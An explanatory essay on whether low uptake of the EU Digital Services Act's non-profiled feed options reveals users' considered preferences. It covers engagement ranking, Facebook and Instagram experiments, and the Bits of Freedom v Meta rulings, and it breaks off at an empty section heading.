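# What opt-out switches for personalised feeds reveal about users' considered preferences

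## Personalised feeds, the switches that turn them off, and three senses of preference

A personalised feed is a stream of posts, videos or products that an online service selects and orders for each user, using data about that user. Examples include Instagram's home screen, TikTok's For You page and YouTube's front page. The software that selects the items is called a recommender system. Large social platforms generally tune theirs to increase engagement, meaning measured use of the service, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

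Since August 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, has required the largest platforms to offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Few people appear to use it, and people use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Yet many say in surveys that they dislike being profiled. It is hard to tell from any one of these facts what users want from a feed. The same difficulty arises for AI systems that learn what people want from how they behave.

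### How ranking works

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, describes how Instagram assembles its main feed. The system gathers the available posts from accounts the user follows and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A lightweight model cuts the pool to roughly 700 posts. Further models predict whether the user will swipe through all of a post's pictures, share it in a direct message, turn the sound on, linger on it or skip it. The system then scores about 500 posts for relevance and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top, with some adjustment to keep a mix of content types. Suggested posts and advertisements reach the same screen through a separate process.

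A common way to turn many predictions into one score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is a prediction about one kind of action, and each w is the weight given to that action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1, a comment a weight of 2 and each expected second of viewing a weight of 0.02. A friend's holiday photo has a 30% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a comment and four expected seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.48. A video of two strangers arguing has a 5% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment and 40 expected seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.05 and ranks higher. Without viewing time in the formula, the photo would rank higher, by 0.40 to 0.25. The predictions are based on the user's past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Engagement-based ranking means ordering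 posts mainly by the user's predicted likelihood of interacting with them.

Instagram predicts how likely a user is to "enjoy" a post. The signals Meta lists for this prediction are likes, comments, reshares and time spent on the post, adjusted for the type of media. None of them comes from asking the user. Instagram also predicts how likely the first post in the feed is to keep the user there for the rest of the session.

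Ranking also depends on its own earlier results, since what a user does with today's posts shapes the predictions for tomorrow's. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, reached a preliminary finding about this feedback loop on TikTok. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains the Commission's concern that repeated recommendations of similar videos, based on a user's earlier interactions, may lead that user into harmful sequences of videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

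### What the law requires

The DSA takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. British law kept the same definition, and *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, a guide from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes it in full. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to analyse or predict such things as their preferences, interests, behaviour or location. Automated use of personal data therefore counts as profiling only if it involves an evaluation or prediction. Instagram's main feed clearly qualifies. A plain newest-first list of posts from accounts the user follows uses personal data (the list of accounts) but involves no prediction about the user, so on a natural reading it falls outside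 the definition.

Three provisions in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) are relevant here. Recital 70 is part of the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties. It states that recommender systems affect what people can find and stimulate their behaviour online, and that platforms should therefore tell users how they prioritise information, including where they do so by profiling. Article 27(3) requires any platform with several options for ordering content to let users select and change their preferred option at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the ordering happens. Article 38 requires very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling "for each of their recommender systems". A very large platform that uses separate systems for its main feed and its short videos must therefore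 offer such an option for each.

Neither article sets a default, so a platform can leave profiling on for everyone and comply by offering the alternative to those who look for it. The articles also set no standard for how good the alternative must be, and the phrase about accessibility is open to interpretation. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of independent audits under the DSA and found that platforms defined the phrase differently. Pinterest's definition required a pop-up and then one-click access, while Snap, the company behind Snapchat, required only that the tools be available to all users.

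In *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024), the legal scholars Urbano Reviglio and Matteo Fabbri write that platforms have in most cases taken a "minimalist" view of Article 27. On this view, platforms must make any existing controls accessible but need not create new ones. Users' control over their feeds therefore depends mostly on Article 38, and so on a single on/off choice.

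Article 27 covers online platforms in general, and the DSA has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. Article 38 covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large. Designation requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The duties under Article 38 begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission made the first designations on 25 April 2023, so those services had to offer options not based on profiling by late August 2023. By 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) included 28 services. YouTube reported 416.6 million monthly users in the EU, Facebook and Instagram 259 million each, and TikTok 135.9 million.

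The Commission's list includes shops as well as social networks. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to spare it the duty to offer recommendations without profiling. The court refused in September 2023, as reported in Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems*. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon also asked the court to annul its designation or, failing that, the part imposing this duty. The Amazon Store was still on the list a year later.

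The September 2022 text of Article 38 named only platforms. The later version, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, adds very large search engines. This addition matters more now because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026), and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply. Article 38 applies to ChatGPT only to the extent that it uses a recommender system.

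### What "off" means

TikTok, Facebook and Instagram all let users turn off the personalised feed, according to the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. The replacement depends on the app. When TikTok announced its version in August 2023, Tubefilter's *The E.U. is getting a depersonalized TikTok algorithm* described a For You page made up of videos popular in the user's area and some from accounts the user follows. Instagram has a view called Following, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and leaves out recommended posts. Instagram's alternative therefore reflects the user's own choices more than TikTok's does, because it shows only accounts she chose to follow.

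Critics accuse YouTube of offering no usable alternative. But Chapman reports that YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after a change of settings and found that the options did influence the recommendations. Meta has had to defend the accessibility of its alternatives in an Amsterdam court.

Public argument tends to treat "non-profiled", "chronological" and "only accounts I follow" as the same thing. They are separate properties, and a feed can have one without the others:

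| Feed | Relies on profiling? | Newest first? | Followed accounts only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's main feed | Yes | No | At the ranking stage, before suggested posts and advertisements join it |
| Instagram's Following view | No | Yes | Yes |
| TikTok's For You page with personalisation off | No | No | No |
| A newest-first list of posts on topics the platform thinks a user likes (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | No |

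These differences limit the conclusions the evidence supports. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, but experiments have mostly tested chronological feeds. If people use Instagram less when it shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, the cause could be the loss of predictions about what they like, the loss of strangers' posts, or the dominance of very recent posts. That result would not show how people would respond to TikTok's alternative.

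TikTok's alternative also remains tied to engagement. A video becomes popular in an area because many people there watched it, so the page reflects what holds other people's attention. Someone who switches off personalisation because she is tired of sensational videos could well end up with more of them. Reviglio and Fabbri call the usefulness of a completely non-personalised experience "quite debatable" and would rather let users set the proportion of personalised posts.

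### Three senses of preference

Suppose a woman opens Instagram at ten in the evening to answer a message. At eleven she is still scrolling, and when she puts the phone down she wishes she had spent the hour differently. Did she want to scroll?

Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her actions. She could have stopped at any moment and did not, so the observer concludes that she wanted to go on. This method is attractive because acting requires giving something up, in this case an hour of her evening, whereas saying what one wants takes little effort. According to Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act* (2024), platforms justify optimising for engagement by assuming that users always choose what they want.

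But a choice can reveal a preference only among the options on offer. At each moment she could take the next post or stop. She could not choose a different feed, so the hour gives no direct evidence about whether she would have preferred one. The inference also assumes that she was choosing, in some meaningful sense, each time she scrolled. The European Commission doubts this in the case of TikTok. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that infinite scroll, which supplies new videos without end, could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them.

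Her stated preference is what she says when someone asks. At eleven she would say that she wants to spend less time on Instagram. At ten past ten, in the middle of a funny video, she might have said she was enjoying herself. Her answers vary with the timing and wording of the question, and with what she thinks a sensible adult should say. They also don't commit her to anything, so she can say on Tuesday night that she wants less Instagram and still open it on Wednesday morning.

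Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed consideration. She would need to know roughly how the feed picks posts, how much sleep or conversation she missed during the hour, and what the alternatives are like. Nobody can observe this preference directly, so a researcher has to infer it from her behaviour, her answers and the conditions in which she gave them. It may differ from her regret. On reflection she might decide that an hour of silly videos was a fair rest after a bad day, and that the guilt at eleven o'clock was mostly habit. Or she might decide that she wants the videos but only for twenty minutes, or that only the posts from friends were worth the time.

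Reviglio and Fabbri draw a related distinction between first-order preferences, which a person expresses in the moment, under stimulus or temptation, and second-order preferences, which are the choices she makes for herself on reflection. They argue that the largest platforms have thrived mostly by stimulating first-order preferences. They also grant that preferences are often ambivalent and short-lived, and philosophers dispute whether people have settled reflective preferences at all.

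The preference gap is the difference between what a user's engagement suggests she wants and what she endorses on reflection. By the signals Meta lists, Instagram's records of that evening contain an hour of evidence that she enjoyed what she saw. The gap is whatever part of that hour she would reject after thinking it over, which may be most of it or none.

### A choice about the selection process

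An opt-out switch looks like a good way to measure that gap. Nearly everything else a platform knows about her tastes comes from whether she likes, skips or lingers over posts that the ranking has already picked. The switch lets her decide about the ranking itself, and that one decision affects how thousands of later posts are chosen. She makes it in a menu, with none of those posts on the screen to tempt her, and so presumably more calmly.

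The switch also avoids the chief weakness of a survey, because a user who turns profiling off has to live with the resulting feed and is worse off if she chose wrongly. Her choice is an action with consequences, and it concerns the same question as a considered judgement about whether to accept profiling. If most users knew about the switch, understood it, had tried a decent alternative and still left profiling on, that would be strong evidence that they accept profiling on reflection, whatever they tell pollsters.

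How platforms build the switch affects how far this holds. Under recital 94 of the DSA, the choice should be directly accessible from the interface where the recommendations appear. This makes the switch easier to find, but it also means that a user decides closer to the moment of scrolling, with less detachment. It also matters whether the choice lasts. A setting that stays off until she changes it records one decision about how she wants the app to work, whereas opening a view such as Following from the home screen is closer to a record of what she felt like on that visit.

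The usual measure is uptake, the share of eligible users who have an option switched on. It puts everyone else in a single group, whether they considered the option and kept their personalised feed, tried the alternative for a day and went back, or had never heard of the switch.

Low uptake therefore has four possible explanations. Users may want ranking because it brings them posts they are glad to see. Platforms may discourage opting out by hiding the switch or by offering an alternative feed too poor to keep using. People may use ranked feeds heavily on impulse, in which case neither the hours they spend nor their failure to opt out is good evidence of what they would endorse. Or users may want their feed ranked differently, which an on/off switch does not let them choose.

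## The view that users want personalised feeds

Platforms explain low uptake by saying that most people prefer the personalised feed. Their argument has four steps:

1. Users who dislike ranking can already leave it.
2. Few of them do.
3. People whom a platform moves to a chronological feed use the service less.
4. Those people also say they are less satisfied with it.

The first step partly holds for Instagram. In December 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told US senators that the company was working on a chronological feed, according to Axios' *The four key moments from Instagram's Hill hearing* (2021). He then announced the Following view in *Two New Ways to Control Your Instagram Feed*, along with Favorites, which shows the latest posts from up to 50 accounts that the user picks. But Instagram did not make the chronological view a lasting setting, so users have to select it each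 time, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best general source for the second step. It reports on a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. On most of those platforms, at most a few percent of people used any ranking control beyond following an account.

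Critics can answer the third step by arguing that ranked feeds exploit impulse, so a drop in use without them shows only that the service has stopped exploiting it. The fourth step is harder to dismiss because it relies on reported satisfaction rather than engagement. Someone who scrolls against her better judgement can still say in a survey that she is unhappy with the app. If satisfaction falls without ranking, then people's behaviour and their stated views both favour ranking, and critics have to explain away both.

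Drawing on leaked documents, Will Oremus of the Washington Post described Facebook's defence of ranking as partly a "paternalistic conviction, backed by data" that its software knows what users want better than they do (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2021). If the satisfaction data are sound, the conviction is less paternalistic than it looks. Someone who has used a chronological feed for three months knows more about it than someone who tells a pollster that she dislikes profiling. On this view, the platform is still listening to its users, but it gives more weight to opinions based on experience of a feed.

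### Facebook switches ranking off

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking in the News Feed for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the test from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main results. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They also scrolled for longer looking for something interesting and saw more advertisements, so Facebook's revenue from them rose.

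The hidden posts are the best evidence here for the platforms' case. Hiding a post is deliberate and strongly suggests that the user did not want to see it. One Techdirt reader objected, however, that he expects some dull posts from old friends and doesn't mind them.

But with ranking off, the people hiding posts were also seeing twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented on one. The researcher noted that Facebook normally cut the distribution of such posts "massively" because users kept complaining about their quality. The test feed was therefore the whole pool of available posts with the main filter removed, rather than a plain list of friends' latest posts. Facebook could have kept those pages out for everyone without predicting anything about anyone, and a feed built that way might have done much better. The test shows that Facebook's pool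 of posts needed filtering, but not that the filter had to use profiling.

The rise in revenue is the oddest result. Techdirt took it as a sign that Facebook does not rank purely for money, since on these figures a company that cared only about profit would have switched ranking off. This is a fair objection to the crudest case against platforms, but it depends on the revenue lasting. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment from the same year, apparently the same one, in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. That is hard to reconcile with people scrolling for longer, unless the News Feed took up a larger share of their shrinking total time. A continuing fall in time spent would also give a company a commercial reason to keep ranking, even if advertising revenue rose in the first week. Techdirt acknowledges that annoyed users might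 eventually have left.

### "Is Ranking Good?"

Three months later a Facebook employee put this question to colleagues in a presentation dated 6 May 2018. The answer was "Probably", and the employee added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous" at Facebook. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published the presentation in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, along with other documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from the company. The employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that use fell immediately wherever Facebook turned it off. Because the presentation was internal, it is hard to dismiss as public relations. People inside the company believed that ranking worked, and they had many experiments to support that belief.

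The same employee had doubts about what ranking did to friendship. On a chronological feed, you have to scroll past a friend's tedious posts. A good ranking algorithm hides those posts, so you can accept almost any friend request, and a connection that used to mean "I care about you" comes to mean that you might one day care about something the other person shares. The employee argued that this discourages personal posts and lets bad content travel further. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, the employee also saw a risk that ranking by engagement favours problematic content, which is often more engaging. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

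If the employee was right about friendship, the February test was not quite fair. Its subjects had built up their friend lists while ranking shielded them from dull posts. When the researcher removed ranking, they saw every post from everyone they had ever casually accepted. People who had used a chronological feed from the start would presumably have added fewer friends and dropped the dull ones. A short test can't measure how satisfied they would have been.

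### Years without ranking

Longer experiments give people time to tidy their lists. Several platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had kept holdout groups, which are sets of users left on a different version of a product for comparison with everyone else. Users in the groups with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the service, and fewer of them kept coming back. These differences lasted for months or years. Twitter began one such group in 2016, and its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, calls the pattern consistent across experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) also reports a substantial fall in time spent, from a separate academic test during the 2020 US election.

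These are the most persuasive behavioural results the platforms have, for two reasons. First, they cover a long period. If people disliked a chronological feed only because it was unfamiliar, the difference should have shrunk as they got used to it and pruned the accounts they followed. Second, they measure retention, meaning whether people return to the service at all. Time spent builds up post by post, with the next video already playing, but a person deciding whether to open the app is not yet looking at anything. The feed therefore influences that decision less, though she may still open the app from habit.

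Cunningham and colleagues attach three caveats. The first is that these experiments compare a chronological feed with the platform's full ranking system, which contains much more than predictions of engagement, including quality scores that rate a post the same way for every viewer. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these scores, mainly by dropping the penalties for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Some of the ranked feed's advantage in retention may therefore come from quality scores, many of which a non-profiled feed could also use.

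The second caveat is that the "chronological" groups usually kept some quality filters, along with rules to stop the feed becoming monotonous. A bare newest-first list would probably have lost even more users. Because some filters remained, missing quality scores can explain only part of the gap.

Third, the experiments measured effects only on the people reading the feed, not on those who post or on the readers' friends. Members of a small holdout group see posts in chronological order, but almost everyone else on the service still sees a ranked feed and writes for one. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when one person opts out today, but a poor guide to what the service would be like if most people did.

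### Mosseri's account of Instagram

Mosseri's descriptions of Instagram's own tests are the main public source for the claim about satisfaction. In 2024 a user asked whether Instagram would add a feed with only followed accounts. Mosseri replied that the company had tried it "a number of times", in remarks that Social Media Today quotes at length. He said that each time a subgroup was happy and quite a few people forgot they were in the test, but overall people used Instagram less and less and reported being less satisfied with it over time. He added that their friends then began to use the app less too, because they were receiving fewer likes, comments and messages.

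The holdout groups could not detect that last effect. If Mosseri is right, a person who leaves the ranked feed makes Instagram slightly worse for her friends, so experiments that measure only her own behaviour underestimate the harm. He gave no figures for this effect.

The people who forgot had not chosen their feed and stayed in it without noticing. This is the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option someone has set for them. The choice of feed seems not to have mattered much to them. But it would be odd to conclude that they wanted a chronological feed because they stayed in one, and it is just as odd to conclude that everyone who stays in the ranked feed wants it. Mosseri's own account therefore weakens the second step of the platforms' argument, though it also supplies the evidence for the third and fourth.

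The happy subgroup raises a problem about averages. Imagine, with invented numbers, that Instagram moves 1,000 people to a chronological feed and asks them to rate the app out of ten before and after. A hundred of them like it much better and raise their score by two points. Three hundred notice no difference. Six hundred like it less and lower their score by one point. The average change is

(100 × 2 + 300 × 0 − 600 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.4

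Instagram could truthfully report that satisfaction fell, even though a tenth of users are clearly better off. The opt-out exists for that tenth, and people who choose a chronological feed are likely to come mostly from it. They know what they are getting, and they have a reason to tidy up the accounts they follow. We can therefore learn little about them from the result for people whom the company assigned to a chronological feed.

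This partly supports the platforms. If most users would be less happy without ranking, a switch that worked well would have low uptake, and 10% in this example would be the right level of uptake. But the average cannot show that nobody needs the option, and Mosseri did not claim in 2024 that nobody does. He said "There's a need here" and pointed to Following, Favorites and a way to pause recommendations for a month.

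### Half the engagement

By September 2026, Mosseri was making the case for personalised feeds more strongly. The Australian government had begun consulting on a law that would require platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations. *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that he briefed Australian journalists that week to launch "Algo Confessions", a series in which celebrities talk about how algorithms help them explore their interests. The Next Web reported that he told them engagement can fall by as much as 50% without ranking and that satisfaction drops sharply.

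"As much as" makes 50% the maximum fall, and Mosseri did not say what the typical fall was or how long it took. The figure is also unlikely to persuade the people he was addressing. Annika Wells, Australia's communications minister, argues that platforms have optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*). For someone who holds that view, halving engagement is roughly the point of the law. The Next Web makes the same objection, and adds that Meta has elsewhere presented extra time on Instagram as a success. The engagement figure cannot establish that the lost time was good for users, so it cannot show that losing it was bad for them.

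Mosseri also offered an explanation, which is the better part of his case. He said that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers", which drown out creators and then friends (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a user follows 100 friends who each post once a week and 20 brands that each post three times a day. Each week, the friends produce 100 posts and the brands produce 420, so about four in five posts come from brands even though she follows five times as many friends.

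The Next Web replies that Instagram created this problem, because the ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting in volume, and the habit persists after the ranking is removed. Ranking may well have encouraged them, but a newest-first feed also rewards frequent posting, and more directly, since each new post goes straight to the top. Brands would have every reason to keep posting often, so Instagram's past ranking probably explains only part of the flood of professional posts.

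A simpler reply is that Instagram could reduce the flood of posts without profiling users, for example by showing at most one post a day from each account or putting personal accounts ahead of businesses. Favorites already lets users limit their feed to the people they care about. Mosseri's point is therefore a strong objection to plain newest-first order, but a much weaker one to other kinds of non-profiled feed.

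### How much the satisfaction scores can bear

Instagram has not published its satisfaction data, so outsiders do not know how many people it surveyed, how far the scores fell, or whether people who had nearly stopped using the app were still responding.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for findings about satisfaction than for those about time spent, where several companies and independent academics have found the same thing. Satisfaction scores are hard to shift. Two platforms at the 2024 workshop used them to judge product changes, and participants agreed that most changes to ranking were too small to register in the scores. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions, one of the largest changes it has made. Cunningham and colleagues report that in one test this raised the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%, while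 other measures barely moved. A sharp fall in satisfaction on Instagram would therefore be exceptional. It is possible, since removing ranking altogether is a much bigger change than adjusting it, but Mosseri may also have been speaking loosely at a press briefing.

Even a large fall would show only that people prefer the ranked feed to the particular alternative in the test, not that they are content with it. In July 2022 Mosseri admitted that Instagram's recommendations were not good enough and reversed recent changes to the app (Hearing, 2022, *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos*). In June 2026 users were still asking for a chronological feed of people they follow, while Mosseri was presenting new ways for them to tell the algorithm which topics they liked (The Next Web, 2026, *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app*).

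Users who give a satisfaction score are also rating the product, which is different from rating how they spent their time. If the woman who was still scrolling at eleven had a chronological feed instead, she might see everything her friends had posted by quarter past ten, find the rest dull, and go to bed. If Instagram asks her the next day how satisfied she is with it, she may well give a lower score than before because it was boring. If someone asks whether she is happy with how she spent the evening, she may say yes. Both answers are honest, but the one about her evening is closer to her reflective preference.

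The Next Web complains that Mosseri gave no figures for regret or wellbeing. Wellbeing figures might not have told us much. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Regret about a particular session is a narrower measure. Some platforms already ask people about their last session when they next open the app, and one recommendation at the workshop was to use such surveys more. Instagram could ask users of both feeds whether their last visit was worth the time. If people on the ranked feed said yes more often, the platforms' case would be much stronger.

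## The view that the switches are too hidden and too poor to measure preference

European digital-rights groups dispute the platforms' premise that users who dislike ranking can already opt out. They argue that Meta and YouTube have made opting out so awkward that low uptake reflects the difficulty more than any liking for profiling. Two Dutch courts have accepted much of the groups' argument about Facebook and Instagram.

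According to these groups, three obstacles each distort uptake differently. Users must first find the option. On Meta's apps, they then had to choose it again every time the app reset itself. On both companies' services, they lose useful functions while it is on.

### Finding the option

In April 2025 four organisations complained about Meta to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator for the DSA: Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group; the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties organisation in Berlin; European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based association of such groups; and Convocation Research + Design. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Complaint against Meta Platforms* counts the steps from each app's opening screen to its chronological feed. EDRi's *Complaint against Google Ireland Ltd*, filed with the Belgian regulator in March 2026, does the same for YouTube.

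| Service | Steps to leave the profiled feed | Steps to return to it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, mobile app (March 2025) | 4 | None: it comes back on reopening |
| Facebook, desktop (March 2025) | 3 | None: it comes back on reopening |
| Instagram, mobile app (March 2025) | 2 | None: it comes back on reopening |
| YouTube, website (February 2026) | At least 5 | 2 |
| YouTube, Android app (February 2026) | 7 | 2 |

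Campaigners made these counts and had a reason to want high numbers, but anyone with a phone could have checked them.

The labels are a bigger obstacle than the four taps, which would hardly slow someone who knew where to go. On Facebook, a user had to open the main menu and pick "Feeds", which doesn't suggest a chronological feed. After that, only the small timestamps on the posts showed her that the order had changed. On YouTube, she has to turn off YouTube History, the record of videos she has watched. EDRi found no mention of a feed without profiling in the menus leading to that setting, or in the screens that ask new users whether to save their history. Someone who wanted such a feed could therefore never connect it with her watch history.

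The organisations behind the Meta complaint conclude that only people who already know about the alternative feeds are likely to find them, and that these people are a small minority. They cite no survey, but on YouTube it is hard to see how else anyone would find the option, except by accident. Some people presumably opt out by accident when they turn off their history to hide their viewing from their family. A count of YouTube users without profiling would include them, although they never made a decision about recommendations. YouTube's uptake could therefore overstate how many people deliberately opt out, as well as understate how many want to.

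Instagram did better, though more so on iPhones than on Android phones. Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, and the summary of its summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), reports that the iPhone app showed a small downward arrow next to "For you", which opened the list of feeds. The Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign of other options. If poor visibility was keeping people away, iPhone users should have opened the Following view more often than Android users did. Meta could check this in its records, though it would have to allow for other differences between the two groups.

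### Choosing again after every reset

Until January 2026, Facebook and Instagram reset the user's choice when she closed the app. The setting for comments lasted an even shorter time, because a user who sorted the comments under one post by date would see the profiled order again under the next.

Someone who opened Facebook on her phone five times a day needed 20 taps a day, or 7,300 a year, to get the chronological feed each time, and none to get the profiled feed.

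The complaint to the Irish regulator argues that this breaks the law on a plain reading, because the right to "modify" a selection under Article 27(3) of the DSA makes little sense if the selection disappears by itself. The complaint also relies on Article 25, which forbids interfaces that manipulate users or impair their ability to decide freely. That article names repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made as a practice on which the Commission may issue guidance. Facebook and Instagram reversed the choice without asking.

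Resets also make uptake hard to define. Instagram users could not keep the chronological feed on between visits, so Meta could count only the visits on which people selected it. Suppose one user always wants a chronological feed but selects it on only one visit in ten because it is a nuisance to keep doing so. Another likes the ranked feed and checks the latest posts on one visit in ten. Their records would look the same, though the first user would opt out permanently if she could.

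### Losing functions

Suppose the woman who opened Instagram at ten in the evening to answer a message had been on the Following view. According to Bits of Freedom's summons, users of Meta's apps had to return to the profiled feed to reach their direct messages or activity overview, so she would have had to go back to the feed she was trying to avoid to answer her friend.

Opting out has a different drawback on YouTube, where users who turn off profiling lose their watch history and find their home page blank except for a standing prompt to turn the history back on. They still get recommendations beside a video as it plays, which EDRi presumes do not rely on profiling. EDRi argues that the blank page breaks Article 38 because it leaves the home page without a non-profiled option, and that YouTube could fill the page with popular or hand-picked videos instead. In a statement on the complaint,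 EDRi (2026) adds that an option on paper is not necessarily a meaningful choice in practice.

When a switch controls several features at once, a user's choice is weak evidence of what she thinks about any one of them. A YouTube user can have profiling, a watch history and a full home page, or none of the three. If she keeps profiling on, she may just want to find last week's recipe video again. This problem would remain even if every user knew about the switch and could reach it with one tap.

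### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, recounts that Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in the Netherlands after talks between them failed. Bits of Freedom used summary proceedings, in which a judge can quickly order provisional measures, because a parliamentary election was due on 29 October 2025. About 9.9 million people in the Netherlands use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram, according to the summons.

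Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, sets out the group's four complaints:

1. Users could not directly and easily reach the non-profiled option.
2. The apps put the profiled feed back at the start of each session and when users moved between sections.
3. Users had no way to make a lasting choice.
4. Those who switched got a noticeably different interface without essential functions.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta was breaking the DSA. It upheld the first complaint for most parts of the two services, and the second and third in full. DLA Piper's commentary *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) explains that the court left the fourth complaint undecided because Bits of Freedom had not asked for a specific remedy.

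The court considered that a user who selects the non-profiled feed has probably thought about the choice. If she then opens another section and the profiled feed comes back, the court did not find it plausible that she meant to return to profiling. It said that having to repeat the choice on every visit leads to "choice fatigue", and it classified resetting the feed as a dark pattern, meaning a design that impairs people's ability to make free and informed decisions.

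In effect, the court declined to treat people's use of the profiled feed after a reset as evidence that they wanted it, which seems right. But the court judged only that choice fatigue was plausible. It did not measure how many people gave up after a few resets.

It gave Meta two weeks to comply with two orders. Meta had to preserve a user's choice of feed when she moved between sections or reopened the app or website. It also had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page and in the Reels (short video) sections of both services. Meta would pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

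Meta had argued that any measures should lapse after the election, when the urgency would be over. It had also argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that the matter belonged to the European Commission and EU-level regulators rather than to national courts. Fabbri concludes from the first two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That goes too far, since a defendant can dispute both how long an order lasts and the deadline for carrying it out. But Meta certainly needed less time than it claimed.

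Meta appealed and asked for the orders to be suspended until 31 January 2026, partly because Apple and Google have to approve new versions of its apps. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave its interim judgment on that request, *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025), on 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent. The judges thought that a quick temporary fix would save little time and carry more risk, and they suspended the orders until 31 December 2025.

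The new interface appeared on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the first ruling. Meta kept about 4% of users on the old one until mid-March, saying it was still tracing bugs. If the share was the same on both services, this was roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram, with some overlap.

By the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, though it still disagreed and said it would contest the finding in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency and money in its ruling of 10 March. It upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million; Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges considered the old maximum too weak an incentive because Meta would have reached it after 50 days.

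On one point that matters for uptake, the judges rejected the group's argument. They found that Instagram users would understand the small downward arrow on the iPhone app, because it is a common symbol for a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the lost functions, since Bits of Freedom had still attached no claim to them. The rulings support the group's case on resets and on most of the hidden controls, but leave open whether a platform may make the alternative feed less useful.

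Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law but does not reassess the facts. The case was still pending on 26 August 2026, when Bits of Freedom published *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), an account of its months of testing the apps. The group concluded that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could bring back the version seen in the rest of the EU.

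### What the auditors checked

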